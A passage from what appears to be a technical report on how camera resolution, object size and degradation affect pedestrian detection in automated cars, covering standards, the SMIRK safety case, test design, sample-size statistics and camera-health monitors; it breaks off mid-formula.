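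Delayed images did little harm when the model kept planning with the car's current position and speed, but repeating an old command was dangerous. A designer who increases the input size therefore has to measure the delay in the complete system. On a real car, one model needed 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but 1.50 seconds typically passed between the camera image and the finished plan. Converting and transferring images took up much of the difference, and would probably take longer with larger images. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 20 metres in 1.5 seconds.

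### A wider lens makes objects smaller

The same study included a real car whose factory-fitted front camera had a field of view of 24.7 degrees. The models were meant for fields of view between 64 and 110 degrees, so Huang and colleagues added a 102-degree camera. On images from the new camera, cropping again shifted the plans 2.4 to 6.4 times as much as an equal cut in resolution.

Replacing a narrow lens with a wide one makes distant objects smaller in the image, which this comparison leaves out. With a sensor 1,920 pixels wide and an ideal lens, a person 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres would be about 149 pixels high with a 24.7-degree field of view and 26 pixels high with a 102-degree one. The wide camera covers the side street but records the distant pedestrian at less than a fifth of the height. A designer who follows the advice to give up resolution before field of view would therefore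 lose distant objects first. A car can avoid the choice by carrying both kinds of camera.

The real-car tests also showed that a model can fail at driving even when its plans change little. LTF, a model that uses three cameras, completed a 143-metre route with one turn in all five trips, at up to 4 metres per second. Huang and colleagues then blacked out its two side cameras. While a human drove, the model's plans in the turn were typically 0.77 metres from the path the car took, compared with 0.73 metres with all cameras. When the model steered, the car left its lane in both trips.

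The same caution applies to lower resolution. A shift of only a few centimetres in recorded scenes doesn't guarantee that a car will drive safely, and none of the closed-loop trips with the real car tested a lower-resolution camera. The route was also short and slow, which makes it a poor test of detecting pedestrians at long range.

### Crashes and official investigations

Poor visibility has also led self-driving cars to crash outside the laboratory. Radecki and colleagues describe a 2014 competition in South Korea where two self-driving cars completed the course on the first day but crashed on the second, after it had rained that morning. The cars crashed mainly because the wet road and humid air disrupted their perception. Radecki and colleagues don't say that either car missed a small object.

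In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies mainly on cameras. The agency acted on reports of four crashes in which a car using the system had entered an area of poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect such conditions and respond to them properly.

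Glare, fog and dust reduce contrast or hide objects, whatever the number of pixels, so the regulator's reasons for opening the case are not specific evidence that camera resolution or object size was a cause. A large vehicle can disappear in glare, and a distant pedestrian can be both small and hidden in fog. To separate the causes in a particular crash, an investigator would need the recorded camera images and the software version in use, and would have to test whether the system detects the object when given the same images at a larger size.

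## What standards, official tests and safety cases require

Standards, official tests and safety cases can help engineers and regulators find weaknesses in a driving system before a crash exposes them, but they seldom state how small an object a detector must find or how poor an image it must handle.

### Standards that set out a process

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a camera that stops sending images. Another international standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector missing a distant child even though the camera works. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that a system can meet ISO 26262 and still be dangerous because it perceives its surroundings too poorly.

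A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 lists the possible hazards and their consequences. For each risk it can't accept, it looks for the conditions that trigger the hazard, changes the function where necessary and tests the known cases. It then searches for dangerous situations that nobody had thought of, and repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is small enough.

A pedestrian 11 pixels high in the network input could be one such triggering condition. The manufacturer might respond by increasing the input size, or by lowering the car's top speed so that it only needs to detect people who are closer. A detector that fails only at low resolution could comply if the manufacturer shows that its failures create no unreasonable risk. It could also pass because nobody identified the condition. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton,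 2021) notes that ISO 21448 offers only a high-level method and leaves the evidence open to interpretation.

ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It too describes a process and sets no minimum object size. A team could document its data and tests thoroughly without including any low-resolution images, and only an attentive assessor would object.

The IEEE P2020 working group defines ways to measure the image quality of automotive cameras, including their noise and how much fine detail they preserve. These measurements don't test the detector, so a camera could do well on them even if the system then shrinks its images threefold and misses every distant pedestrian.

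### The US braking rule

A track test of a complete car is harder to satisfy with documents alone. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, applies to new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour for vehicles and 45 for pedestrians.

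These speeds indirectly determine how small a pedestrian the detector must be able to find. The table assumes a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and the earlier example of a 1,920-pixel camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Stopping distances come from the dry-road formula used in the stop-sign tests, with a one-second reaction time.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Person's height in native image | Person's height in 640-pixel input |
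|---|---|---|---|
| 15 miles per hour | 10 m | 173 pixels | 58 pixels |
| 30 miles per hour | 26 m | 66 pixels | 22 pixels |
| 45 miles per hour | 48 m | 35 pixels | 12 pixels |

With this camera, a detector that misses only people less than 35 native pixels high could pass at every speed. An automatic system that reacts in less than a second can brake later, when the person appears larger in the image, so it could pass with a weaker detector. But if the system shrinks its images to 640 pixels, it has to detect a person about 12 pixels high to stop from the top speed, which would be difficult for many detectors.

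Testing a new car with a clean lens gives little information about how the same car would perform with a degraded camera, so the provisions on malfunctions are more relevant. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* lists a requirement to inform the driver of any malfunction, and of any adjustment that stops the system from performing as required. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has also proposed a procedure to check that systems can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. Whether the procedure would catch a camera that still works but delivers a softer image depends on what counts as a malfunction.

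Software can detect some such faults. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that compare a camera's noise and lighting with those of normal images. Other researchers have used this approach to find water droplets. A switch to a lower-resolution mode should be even easier to detect, because it shows in the camera's settings. The software would still need to be given the resolution at which the car's detector becomes unsafe.

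NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires compliance by 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed delaying both dates by two years. The delay is still only a proposal, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* treats it as settled. A carmakers' association is also challenging the rule in court. It says the requirements are practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

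CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA based its proposal partly on preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, in which braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. At higher speeds, a car must detect pedestrians from farther away, where they appear smaller in the image, and darkness adds noise. The results are consistent with small, noisy objects being part of the problem, but slow processing or weak braking could also explain the failures at high speed.

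Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, also drives cars towards adult and child dummies on a test track. A car whose detector misses only people beyond the stopping distance could still score well, and a test with a clean camera can't show how the detector performs when the camera degrades.

### SMIRK: a safety case that stops at 80 metres

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies rarely publish theirs, so Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and published its whole safety case. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

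SMIRK's radar reports any object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. A small YOLOv5 detector then looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. Before the car brakes, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data. The cage uses a neural network to compress and rebuild the image, then rejects the image if the copy differs too much from the original. This should prevent the car from braking for traffic cones and other harmless objects.

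Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images with figures that it had never seen:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
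| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version of SMIRK meets all four requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with a safety cage does. That version falls short of the last requirement, which is success in 99% of sequences. In reporting the test results, they use a failure limit of 3% instead of 1%. The detector alone meets that requirement but makes too many false detections.

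The cage accounts for nearly all the extra misses. About 92% of the correct detections it rejected were of a male construction worker, presumably because his clothing looked unlike anything in the training images. A degraded camera could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Noise would make images harder to rebuild, so the cage might reject them and the car would not brake, even if the detector had found the pedestrian. Blur could make images smoother and easier to rebuild, so the cage might not detect that the camera was out of focus.

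SMIRK must also identify pedestrians whatever their size in the image, but this requirement applies only within 50 metres. The camera has a resolution of 752 × 480 pixels and a focal length of about 900 pixels, so a 1.2-metre child is about 22 pixels high at 50 metres and 14 at 80 metres. With the cage active, SMIRK found children in 99.4% of images within 80 metres and in 76.0% beyond. The requirements end at 80 metres, so the lower rate beyond that doesn't violate them.

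The limit is based on the 78 metres a car travels in four seconds at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h. If a child runs towards the car at 15 km/h, a four-second warning has to come at 94 metres, where the detector is much less reliable. The detector would usually have time to try again, since the car needs only about 46 metres to stop on a dry road. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, but it hit the pedestrian in two of them, both of which began with the person no more than 20 metres away.

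A lower-resolution camera would bring the weak range closer. If the camera delivered half as many pixels in each direction and the network received them without enlargement, a child at 40 metres would span as few pixels as one at 80 metres does now. SMIRK's safety case doesn't cover this. Its operating conditions specify clear daytime weather and no dirt on the sensors, and all its images have the same native resolution. One data requirement calls for examples of known system failures, but the generated scenes vary only the figures and how they move, so a detector that fails only at low resolution would pass.

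### Fourteen missed images before a crash

SMIRK counts misses in individual images and in sequences of five. The number of misses a car can tolerate depends on the rest of the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) works through a safety case for a car approaching a stationary one. A tracker keeps a record of the stationary car when the detector briefly misses it, but drops it after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At the paper's speed of 40 km/h and rate of ten images per second, those 14 images last 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels about 16 metres.

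Their safety case estimates the rate of dangerous misses per image as

rate = chance of meeting a stopped car × chance of missing it × chance that the miss causes a crash

Salvi and colleagues assume one stopped car every 500 metres, which gives a chance of 0.0022 per image. They put the chance of a miss at 0.232, based on tests of a large YOLOv5 model on recorded driving images. They also assume that every miss causes a crash, so the last factor is 1. Multiplying the three gives a crash probability of 0.00051 per image, or one crash every 2.2 kilometres. No car could go on sale with such a crash rate, and they leave it to a safety expert to decide what rate is acceptable.

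The tracker makes the real risk much lower than this worst case, but how much lower depends on whether misses are independent. If they were, the chance of 14 in a row would be 0.232¹⁴, or about one in 770 million. Misses caused by size or blur are not independent, because a car that is too small to detect in one image is almost as small in the next, and an unfocused lens blurs all 14. In the faster of the real drives towards a stop sign described earlier, five detectors failed to recognise the sign for about 20 metres, more than the 16 metres that lead to a crash here.

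Salvi and colleagues sort their evidence by weather, road type, time of day and several measures of image quality, including blur. They exclude two combinations of conditions in which the detector was unreliable. Object size isn't among the conditions, so a detector could miss small cars in clear daylight without triggering any exclusion. Their runtime monitor, a program that warns when conditions are unfavourable, caught none of the dangerous misses in the validation images. A neural-network monitor caught most of them but raised false alarms in 77% of the images, which would make the driving function nearly useless.

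### Small and blurred at the same time

A detector can perform well on average in a test set that contains few images of small pedestrians. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC) as a remedy. A slice is a group of test images that share a condition. Engineers name the risky conditions, optionally with help from a language model, and give each one a weight. Each image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, and the engineers examine the highest-scoring images.

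Hüger, who works at the automotive software company CARIAD, tried this on 1,000 street images and selected 200 of them:

| Slice | Weight | Share of all 1,000 images | Share of the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian possibly hidden by a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
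| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

RISC requires evaluators to report when a slice has too few images, but it doesn't require them to collect more or withhold the result. A detector could therefore complete the protocol with almost no evidence from night scenes, as this one did, provided the evaluators report the shortage.

RISC also doesn't require evidence for combinations of conditions. Hüger asks the language model for ten high-risk combinations, but all six slices in the trial are single conditions. An image with a small pedestrian and motion blur scores 0.20, lower than an image with only a possibly hidden pedestrian. The totals also don't show how often the two conditions coincided. Of the 200 selected images, 166 were in the small-pedestrian slice and 21 in the blur slice, so all 21 blurred images could be among the 34 without a small pedestrian.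 Both slices would then look covered, although nobody had tested the detector on a small, blurred pedestrian. A separate slice for small, blurred pedestrians would fix this.

The way the trial identifies small pedestrians is a more serious problem. An image enters that slice when a detector returns a small box around a person. If the detector misses the only distant pedestrian in a scene, the slice excludes the image and therefore the kind of failure it should reveal. A small YOLOv8 model found 12.7% of the pedestrians in the selected images but only 4.5% in a random sample, partly because the selection favours images in which the detector found someone. Human labels or a map of where pedestrians are likely to be would avoid this bias.

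The protocol concentrates engineers' time on the conditions they have named, but Hüger's main result doesn't show whether it finds more dangerous misses overall. The share of images with a "critical failure" was 34.0% in the random sample and 98.5% in the selected set. A miss counts as critical only if the image belongs to at least one slice, and only 366 of the 1,000 images do. A random sample could therefore reach only about 37% on average, even if the detector missed someone in every image.

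### Whether IoU and mAP are evidence of safety

Cheng and colleagues argue that IoU has no direct correlation with safety. In their example, a car treats everything outside a detected box as free road, so a detection is safe only if the box contains the whole pedestrian. IoU measures how much the detected box overlaps the labelled one, so a box can score high and still leave out part of the pedestrian.

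Suppose a person at 50 metres occupies a box 14 pixels wide and 34 high. A detected box that is only 10 pixels wide but otherwise correct has an IoU of 0.71 and counts as a success, although it leaves out about 20 centimetres of the person. A box of 24 × 44 pixels around the same person has an IoU of 0.45 and counts as a miss, although a car that avoids the box would also avoid the person. mAP is based on IoU, so it has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues add that a safety argument based on mAP would need a perfect score.

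Researchers have proposed enlarging every detected box by the largest factor that any training example required, for instance 1.9 times in width and 1.2 times in height. Their argument assumes that the training images faithfully represent what the car will meet. When they checked it with a formal proof program, they found that it also needed a simple rule of geometry and the assumption that the hand-drawn boxes contain the whole pedestrian. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because people have trouble labelling very small pedestrians and a degraded camera produces images unlike those used in training. The method also does nothing for a pedestrian the detector has missed completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

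The usual scores still help engineers choose between detectors tested on the same images. Borg and colleagues kept an IoU threshold of 0.5 for SMIRK because a simple measure makes a safety case easier to understand. They also saw that some boxes around distant children overlapped too little to count as correct, even though braking for the children would still have been right.

Safety evidence has to include the driving situation as well as the detector's bounding boxes. Ferreira and colleagues cite research on an obstacle detector whose errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. A detector with a slightly lower mAP could be safer if it misses fewer people within the car's stopping distance.

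## How to test a detector for missed small objects

Standards and official tests largely leave it to manufacturers to check whether their detectors miss small objects. The seven steps below are one possible test. Parts of it come from published work, and the rest follows from evidence in earlier sections or from arithmetic.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Calculate the smallest object that the system must detect | Ferreira and colleagues describe the principle for a robot; the figures for a car are arithmetic |
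| 2. Compare three versions of each image | inferred; Hardy and colleagues tested all three versions, but for another purpose |
| 3. Combine low resolution with blur and noise | inferred from tests of simulated faults |
| 4. Plot recall against object size | the tiling experiments on drone images did this; the fixed size groups follow Hardy and colleagues |
| 5. Label objects from a better source than the test image | inferred from a check of human labelling by Hosoya and colleagues |
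| 6. Count independent objects | standard statistics |
| 7. Set a pass rule and a response to degradation | published camera monitors suggest responses; the rule and speeds are inferred |

### The smallest object that matters

Every detector misses objects that are small enough, so a test needs a target size. Ferreira and colleagues describe how safety engineers turn a general aim into a limit that a machine can check. For an industrial robot that must not hit people, engineers compare its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that its laser senses. This is harder with a camera, because pixels don't directly give the distance to a pedestrian. But the camera's geometry links a pedestrian's distance to their height in the image, so a tester can convert a stopping distance into a target height in pixels.

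The car has to detect a person no later than at this distance:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car at 60 km/h travels 8.3 metres during a 0.5-second delay between the camera image and the start of braking. Braking at 7 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road, takes another 19.8 metres, for a total of about 28 metres. At that distance, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records a child 1.1 metres tall as 39 pixels high. Resizing the image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide reduces the child's height to 13 pixels.

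The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Deceleration | Delay | Distance | Child's height in native image | Child's height in 640-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 28 m | 39 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 7 m/s² | 1.0 s | 37 m | 30 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 3.5 m/s², as on a wet road | 0.5 s | 48 m | 23 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 3.5 m/s², as on a wet road | 1.0 s | 56 m | 20 pixels | 7 pixels |

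The delay has to include all the time between capturing the image and applying the brakes. If the system takes ten images per second and brakes only after three detections in a row, the first detection must come 0.2 seconds earlier. On a dry road, this moves the limit from 28 to 32 metres and reduces the child's height in the native image from 39 to 35 pixels.

In the tiling experiments, a small YOLOv10 model found half of the objects that were about 14 pixels tall, so it would detect a 13-pixel child close to half the time. These results came from drone images and can't replace a test on street video, but they suggest that the target would be hard to meet even on a dry road.

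### Three versions of every image

A low recall at the target size doesn't show whether the remedy is a better camera, a larger input or more training. To find out, a tester can make the three versions of each image described earlier:

- A is the original.
- B is the original after shrinking it and enlarging it back to its first dimensions.
- C is the shrunken image, left small.

All three contain the same objects, with the same backgrounds and the same parts hidden, so those conditions can't explain a difference in recall. B and C also contain the same information, apart from rounding. The drop from A to B therefore measures detail loss, and the drop from B to C measures the size effect.

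A detector that resizes its input automatically will spoil this comparison. If it enlarges C to B's input size, the network receives nearly the same picture twice and the size effect seems to disappear. To prevent this, the tester can set a smaller input size for C or place C on a plain grey background with the dimensions of A. It is worth trying both, because large grey borders are rare in the training images of most detectors.

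The tester should also choose how much to shrink the image based on the question being tested. To find out how many more small objects a system with a 1,920-pixel camera misses when its network input is 640 pixels, the tester feeds A to the network at 1,920 pixels and shrinks the image threefold for B and C. To imitate a camera that has switched to a lower-resolution mode, the tester shrinks the image to that mode's resolution and then applies whatever resizing the real system uses.

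Retraining the detector on B, and separately on C, shows how much of each drop is avoidable. These recall figures are invented to show the method:

| Version | Recall before retraining | Recall after retraining on that version |
|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.90 | not retrained |
| B, shrunk and enlarged | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| C, shrunk and left small | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Before retraining, recall falls by 0.10 from A to B and by another 0.30 from B to C. Detail loss accounts for a quarter of the total drop and the size effect for three quarters. Retraining on B recovers 0.04, so part of the apparent detail loss came from blur that the detector had not been trained on. The remaining 0.06 is the best estimate of how much recall this detector loses because of missing detail, although a different network might recover more of it.

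Retraining on C recovers 0.15 of recall, probably by reducing scale mismatch. The retrained detectors still differ by 0.19 on images that hold the same information, probably because the grid is coarse and small boxes are hard to match. In this example, the designer should first enlarge the input and retrain, which would raise recall from 0.50 to 0.84. A sharper camera could add at most about 0.06 more, unless the detector also improves.

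Extra training can improve a detector whatever images it uses, so a careful tester would also retrain a copy on A for the same number of passes and repeat each run from several random starting points. Hosoya and colleagues trained detectors with both kinds of altered image but left small objects out of the labels, so their results don't show how much ordinary retraining would recover.

Hardy and colleagues measured all three versions while studying super-resolution. Their Faster R-CNN detected people in COCO photographs with an AP of 0.545 on the originals, 0.413 after a fourfold reduction and bicubic enlargement, and 0.387 on the reduced photographs without enlargement. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that detail loss lowered AP by 0.132 and the size effect lowered it by only 0.026.

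Neither figure measures its effect exactly. The best super-resolution network raised AP from 0.413 to 0.456 without any new information from the camera, so at least 0.043 of the apparent detail loss was recoverable. The figure for the size effect may be too low, because many versions of Faster R-CNN automatically enlarge small inputs. The fourfold reduction was also severe. It leaves a child 39 pixels high at less than 10 pixels, and missing detail should matter more at that size than after a mild reduction.

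### Crossing resolution with blur and noise

A camera fault can degrade an image in several ways at once, and testing each one alone may underestimate the harm. Suppose a detector finds 90% of children in clean images, 80% at half resolution and 80% with noise. If the losses simply added, it would find 70% in images with both faults. It could find only 45% if it relied on fine detail to tell a child from noise. It could find more than 70%, because shrinking an image by averaging its pixels suppresses noise.

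To find such interactions, the tester runs the detector on every combination. Four resolutions, three levels of blur and three levels of noise make 36 conditions. With 500 images, that is 18,000 runs, which take about three minutes at 10 milliseconds each. Testing different object sizes takes no extra runs, because one set of images can contain people at many distances.

The program should apply each effect in the order it occurs in a camera: lens blur, sampling by the sensor, noise, processing and compression, and finally the system's own resizing. The width of the blur in pixels should change with the resolution. A lens that spreads a point of light over four pixels at full resolution spreads it over only two in a mode with half as many pixels across the same sensor. Applying a four-pixel blur to both images would double the lens blur in the low-resolution mode.

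Noise also depends on whether the low-resolution mode averages neighbouring sensor cells or skips some of them. A tester who doesn't know which method the camera uses should measure the noise in both modes by filming a plain grey card.

A few of the 36 conditions then need real captures, since a simulation can produce the right number of misses for the wrong reasons. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 100 people in the simulated images and 20 of the same 100 in the real ones. If 17 of the missed people are the same, the simulation is probably a good substitute. If only 4 are the same, it predicts who goes undetected no better than chance. The most useful conditions to check are those close to the pass mark, where a small error in the simulation would change whether the detector passes.

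### Recall by object size

A single recall figure depends on how many large objects are in the test set. Plotting recall against object size, at the deployed system's confidence threshold, avoids this problem and shows the size at which the detector starts to fail.

Test results should show false alarms beside the curve, at the same threshold, because a manufacturer could otherwise raise recall simply by lowering the threshold. In the images that Hüger selected for small pedestrians, for instance, a small YOLOv8 model at a threshold of 0.25 found 298 of 2,210 pedestrians and made 178 false detections. A rate that looks low per image can still mean frequent false detections. At 30 images per second, one false detection in every thousand images is 108 per hour, although requiring several detections in a row would remove many of them.

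The usual COCO size classes are a poor basis for comparing resolutions, because shrinking an image moves objects from one class to another. NRTK's demonstration met this problem when its medium-sized objects shrank into the small class. The results of Hardy and colleagues show how misleading the classes can be. They sorted people by their size in each shrunken set of photographs, before any enlargement:

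| Size class in the shrunken photographs | AP at half scale | AP at quarter scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 0.507 | 0.387 | −0.120 |
| Small | 0.394 | 0.322 | −0.072 |
| Medium | 0.683 | 0.688 | +0.005 |
| Large | 0.752 | 0.716 | −0.036 |

The overall score fell by more than the score in any size class. Many people who counted as medium at half scale counted as small at quarter scale, which lowered the overall score without lowering the medium one. Medium-sized people even seem slightly easier to detect at the lower resolution, but a medium-sized person at quarter scale is twice as wide and high in the original photograph as one of the same pixel size at half scale.

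Recall for the small class can even rise while the detector gets worse at finding the same objects. Suppose a detector finds 40 of the 100 small objects in a test set and 90 of the 100 medium ones. After the tester halves the resolution, it finds only 30 of the original small objects. But 60 of the medium objects now count as small, and it finds 42 of those. Recall for the small class rises from 40% to 45% (72 of 160) because easier objects have joined it.

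When Hardy and colleagues compared enlargement methods, they avoided this problem by keeping each person in the same size class before and after enlargement. They also replaced COCO's three size classes with 24 narrower ones. For the quarter-scale photographs, each class spanned 125 pixels of area, from 1–125 up to 2,876–3,000. The narrower classes showed gains among the smallest people that COCO's small class, which covers all areas up to 1,024 pixels, would have hidden.

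To test camera resolution, the tester can assign each object to a size group once, by its height in the native image, and keep it in that group for every version of the image. Groups of 20–28, 28–39 and 39–55 pixels would place the dry-road target at a boundary and give detail on both sides of it. Each group's upper limit is about 1.4 times its lower limit, so halving an object's size moves it down two groups.

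Distance in metres is the better scale for the final decision, since the car needs to detect people while they are beyond its stopping distance. Pixel height is still needed, because an adult 1.7 metres tall at 44 metres is as high in the image as the child at 28. Plotting the same results against each scale shows what sizes the detector can resolve and whether it detects people soon enough.

Partly hidden people need a separate curve. If only a child's head is visible above a parked car, the visible part may be 8 pixels high although the whole child would be 39. Grouping the child by visible height would make the detector seem bad at finding distant people, while grouping by full height would make it seem bad at finding people 39 pixels high. Recording both heights helps separate the effect of distance from the effect of being partly hidden.

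### Labels that don't depend on the test image

Measuring recall requires a list of the objects in each image. In most datasets, people make that list by looking at the images, and they miss small objects too. Hosoya and colleagues tested this by having one of the researchers act as a detector and draw boxes on 500 random photographs from COCO's validation set. They scored his boxes against COCO's labels at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 and compared him with EfficientDet-D7, a leading detector of the time.

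The researcher was clearly better than the detector on medium and large objects but no better on small ones. Although he worked meticulously, his precision and recall for small objects were far from perfect. Hosoya and colleagues took this as circumstantial evidence of a limit on how well people can label small objects, and they asked whether detectors had already reached it.

The check can't establish that detectors see small objects as well as people do. It involved one person, and COCO's labels came from other people with the same limits. If he found a distant cyclist whom COCO's labellers had missed, his correct box counted as an error. EfficientDet had also trained on COCO's labels, so it could learn the labellers' habits. In a crowded image, for example, they normally draw at most ten boxes per class and may put a single box around the rest, so which small objects get their own box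 depends partly on their judgement.

If the list of people used in a safety test is drawn from the test images, it leaves out anyone the labellers couldn't see, and a detector that misses the same people will score too high. A degraded camera makes the error worse, because the labellers and the detector both miss more people in its images.

Images with simulated faults can reuse the labels of the sharp originals, but real captures need labels from another source. One option is to mount a second camera with a longer lens beside the first. With a focal length of 4,000 pixels, it would record the child at 28 metres as 156 pixels high. If the cameras are 20 centimetres apart, parallax shifts the child by about 7 pixels in the test image, and the tester has to correct for this before comparing boxes.

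A long lens covers only a narrow part of the scene. On a test track, the tester can instead place dummies at surveyed positions and calculate where they should appear in the image. This requires an accurate measurement of the camera's direction, but at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of a tenth of a degree moves the calculated box by less than 2 pixels.

It also helps to have people label the degraded images separately. Anyone on the reliable list whom they miss was probably not visible to a human in that image. If the detector misses someone the labellers found, the image evidently held enough information, so the detector needs work. If both miss the person, a better camera or a lower speed is more likely to help. This test is imperfect because a detector may pick up patterns that people overlook.

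### How many objects a test needs

A detector that misses none of 20 children may still miss one child in ten. Suppose its true miss rate is 1% and the children are independent of each other. The probability that it finds all of n children is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A test with 299 children and no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. If the tester wants to allow for some misses, the test has to be larger:

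| Misses allowed | Objects needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would detect all 299 children only 22% of the time. One with a miss rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. Allowing one or two misses in a larger sample makes a good detector more likely to pass, while a pass still gives the same confidence that the miss rate is below the limit.

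The tester has to fix the number of objects and the number of allowed misses in advance. A detector that misses exactly 1% of children has a 5% chance of passing the 299-child test. If the manufacturer may repeat the test with new children, that detector has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Video frames of the same child are not independent, because a detector that misses the child in one frame will probably do so in the next. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a set of frames is worth:

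effective number = number of frames ÷ (1 + (frames per child − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between frames of the same child ranges from 0, when a miss in one frame doesn't help predict misses in the others, to 1, when all the frames give the same result. At a correlation of 0.9, 30 frames of each of 299 children, or 8,970 frames in total, are equivalent to only about 331 independent observations. The same number of frames from ten children, 897 each, would be equivalent to about 11.

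Test encounters with children may not be statistically independent. If all 299 encounters use the same dummy in front of the same hedge, the test only shows how well the detector finds that dummy there. Varying the clothes, backgrounds, light and poses is as important as the number of encounters.

A 1% limit on misses makes more sense for encounters than for single images, because no detector described earlier in the report finds 99% of small objects in single images. In an encounter, the car approaches a child, and the result is a miss if the system hasn't confirmed the child by the required distance or loses the child afterwards. Counting encounters takes into account the benefit of tracking and of repeated chances to detect the same person. It also treats a long run of failed frames as a single dangerous event.

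The three-version comparison needs fewer objects than separate tests would, because it uses the same ones each time. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, the detector finds 130 only in version A and 30 only in version B. Recall is then 0.10 lower in B, with a standard error of about 0.012. With a different 1,000 people for each version, and recall of 0.90 in A and 0.80 in B, the standard error would be about 0.016.

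### A pass rule and a slower car

A pass rule built from these parts can be short. For a car at 60 km/h on a dry road, it might allow at most one missed child in 473 independent encounters, counting a child as missed if the detector hasn't found them by the time the car is 28 metres away. It would also limit false braking. These numbers depend on how much risk regulators and the public will accept, and the evidence doesn't determine them, so the manufacturer should choose and publish them before testing.

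The rule should apply separately to every degraded condition in which the system may continue to drive. Averaging the conditions would let good results in clear images hide failures in noisy ones. Where a condition fails, the manufacturer can either forbid driving in it or lower the speed. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives

speed = √(deceleration² × delay² + 2 × deceleration × distance) − deceleration × delay

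Suppose a system that feeds native pixels to its network reliably detects children down to 39 pixels high. If the camera drops to half its resolution, a child is 39 pixels high at 14 metres instead of 28, and the formula gives a safe speed of about 40 km/h. At a third of the resolution, the distance is 9.4 metres and the safe speed is about 31 km/h. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, halving the detection distance lowers the safe speed by only a third.

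This calculation assumes that 39 pixels are still enough in the low-resolution mode. If the fault also adds blur or noise, the tester has to read the detection distance from the recall curve for that condition. Slowing down abruptly in fast traffic is also dangerous, so on a motorway the system may have to warn the driver and hand over control.

### Whether a monitor notices lost resolution

A lower speed helps only if the car can detect that its camera has degraded. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by what they check: whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, whether the image resembles the training data, or whether the detector is likely to be wrong. It notes that these checks overlap only partly. For example, a detector may cope with an image unlike its training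 data, or fail on one that resembles it.

A monitor that reads only the image's dimensions would catch a switch from 1,920 pixels to 960 (version C). But some cameras may enlarge a low-resolution image to 1,920 pixels before sending it (version B). The dimensions then stay the same, so a monitor can detect the change only from the picture itself.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to recognise twelve camera faults in single driving images. The network estimates the severity of each fault from 0 to 1, and a formula combines them into one health score:

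health = (1 − severity₁)^weight₁ × (1 − severity₂)^weight₂ × …

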